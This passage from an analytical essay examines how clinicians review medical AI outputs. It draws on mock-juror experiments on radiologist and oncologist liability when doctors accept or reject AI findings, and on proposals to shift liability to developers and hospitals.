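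Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor reading one X-ray at a time would have little chance of working this out, but a hospital could at least have seen that the algorithm was failing by comparing its results with several hundred patients' final diagnoses. Clinicians often can't look up a system's likely weaknesses either. For example, fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data.

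In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians clear, limited tasks, along with training and monitoring. In the long term, he wants developers to test how well their systems work with minimal help from clinicians. He also wants experts to audit random samples of the outputs once the systems are in use. Systems that work with so little help could also serve places with few doctors.

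A strong argument for testing the software alone is that it would reveal the AI system's own error rate. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether review helps or, as in the PulmoFoundation trial, adds errors. But a test on accurate records would miss shared errors, and the small hospitals Price worries about couldn't each carry out the thousands of audits needed to test very accurate software. They would have to pool their results or rely on a regulator.

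*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, goes further, arguing that oversight often becomes "symbolic rather than substantive" because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). It also argues that AI can spread existing inequities at great scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The last point is plausible because a bias that one clinician can't detect in a whole group is even harder to detect in a smaller group within it.

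Clinicians in the children's emergency department removed most unsupported statements from AI drafts. Their review was a real safeguard, so "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. But they were much worse at fixing abbreviations, and the rules would not have required the hospital to discover this difference.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that oversight requiring a clinician to be constantly available is unrealistic in many poorer countries and may even add risk. They emphasise automation bias, but clinicians in the Kenyan trial mostly erred by not following good alerts.

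Proposals include treating AI output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the software. Moving liability would give hospitals and developers a financial reason to measure how well review works. None of them would make a reviewer better at recognising a wrong output.

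### The case for keeping the clinician answerable

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend the clinician's responsibility in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but their argument is about what happens after the diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

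Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and there is often no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines describe the patients researchers studied, but a doctor's own patient may have several diseases, no one at home to help, or goals that no trial measured. Good care can therefore mean departing from the standard recommendation, and Parsons and Rodman think a person has to answer for that choice. They also argue that a doctor who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

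This is a good argument for having a doctor make the treatment decision with the patient, but a much weaker one for relying on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. It is fair to hold a surgeon responsible for recommending an operation to a frail patient who wants to keep walking. It is less fair to blame the surgeon for a software measurement error that nobody could have checked at the bedside.

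Parsons and Rodman also say ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. Many reviewers don't meet this condition. A doctor with half a minute to review a draft, for example, may have a stake in the outcome without reasoning about the decision. Their position is closer to Price's than it first seems, because he also wants clinicians to have a defined role that they can perform.

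Accountability may make doctors better reviewers, but it could also make them more cautious about contradicting the software, depending on which mistakes courts punish.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 US adults judged two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

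The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. Some heard nothing about it, while others learned that an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some of those who learned the AI's result also learned its error rate. The figures below are for the brain bleed and come from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

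| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. In both cases the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's answer changed only how blameworthy that mistake seemed. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but the rise to 72.9% is too large to be explained that way. Real juries hear experts from both sides and deliberate, so the exact percentages may be different in court.

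A lawsuit over a missed disease also gives a misleading picture of how often doctors are right to disagree with AI. Suppose software examines 10,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed, and flags 90% of the scans with a bleed and 10% of those without. It flags 45 real bleeds and raises 995 false alarms, so a radiologist has to dismiss about 22 false alarms for every real bleed flagged. Those correct dismissals don't lead to lawsuits over a missed bleed, so a jury sees only a case in which the radiologist dismissed a correct flag.

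Information about error rates can partly correct this. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, though a doctor needs time for it.

### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Treatment decisions may produce a different pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants a scenario in which a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. Each participant read one version, in which the hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably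 careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts that German courts rely on heavily. The researchers had excluded the 43% of participants who didn't finish or failed attention checks.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
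|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants rated doctors lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, by 0.71 points among US adults. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, which could itself lower the rating. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Among US adults, the AI's support added 0.42 points to a doctor's rating for either dose, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the AI had recommended.

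When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, these two effects work against each other, so participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. The experiment therefore suggests that liability gives doctors little reason to follow an unusual and mistaken recommendation. The pressure to defer is strongest when the AI recommends the usual treatment for a patient who needs something else, which is when Parsons and Rodman most want doctors to use their own judgement.

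The pressure may still be modest. Every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale, even though the patient was harmed in every version. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had earlier found the same pattern among 2,000 US adults, so the result doesn't depend on one sample, but both studies used the same invented case.

### Whether fear of liability makes clinicians defer

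These experiments suggest how fear of a lawsuit could lead a radiologist to accept a false alarm. A jury may be harsh on a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag, while a patient sent for another scan that finds nothing has lost time and money but probably has no case. Bernstein calls the likely result "defensive medicine", extra tests that protect the doctor more than the patient.

The brain-bleed figures roughly show the size of this incentive. Suppose a radiologist weighs only the cost of another scan against the risk of losing a lawsuit, and orders the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. If a flag raises the chance of losing from 56% to 73%, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. This assumes that patients sue equally often with or without a flag, but they might sue more often with one because some hospitals keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images, as *Radiologist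 burnout* notes.

The incentive is the opposite when the AI has not flagged a scan. In the experiment, participants were most lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong. A radiologist who agrees with a mistaken all-clear may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one who made the same mistake alone. If radiologists came to expect this, they would have slightly less legal reason to search unflagged scans carefully, which could lead to more errors of omission.

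No published study appears to have measured whether fear of liability makes clinicians follow wrong outputs. The experiments by Bernstein, Tobia, Tacconelli and their colleagues measured how people judge doctors. The fear is well documented. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But lawsuits over AI are still rare. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US reports seeing almost none.

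Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't defer to AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. The survey doesn't rule out deference in practice, because a radiologist can be sure that a flag is wrong and still order a scan for legal protection. Lawton and colleagues predict that many clinicians will instead refuse to take the risk and turn the software off.

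An experiment could distinguish these responses. Researchers could tell a random half of the radiologists that the hospital will store the AI's findings and disclose them in any lawsuit, then plant false alarms and false all-clears among the scans. If fear of liability causes deference, the radiologists who expect disclosure should order more tests after false alarms than the others do. The false all-clears would show whether they also search unflagged scans less carefully.

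The AMA is trying to change the incentives. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA has assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health organisations. In November 2026 it also called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors if they require staff to use a particular product.

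Such a shield might reduce defensive testing, but it could also weaken the personal stake that Parsons and Rodman value. Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require the clinician to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error may not have used the product as intended, and the shield would not protect doctors in the cases where they want it.
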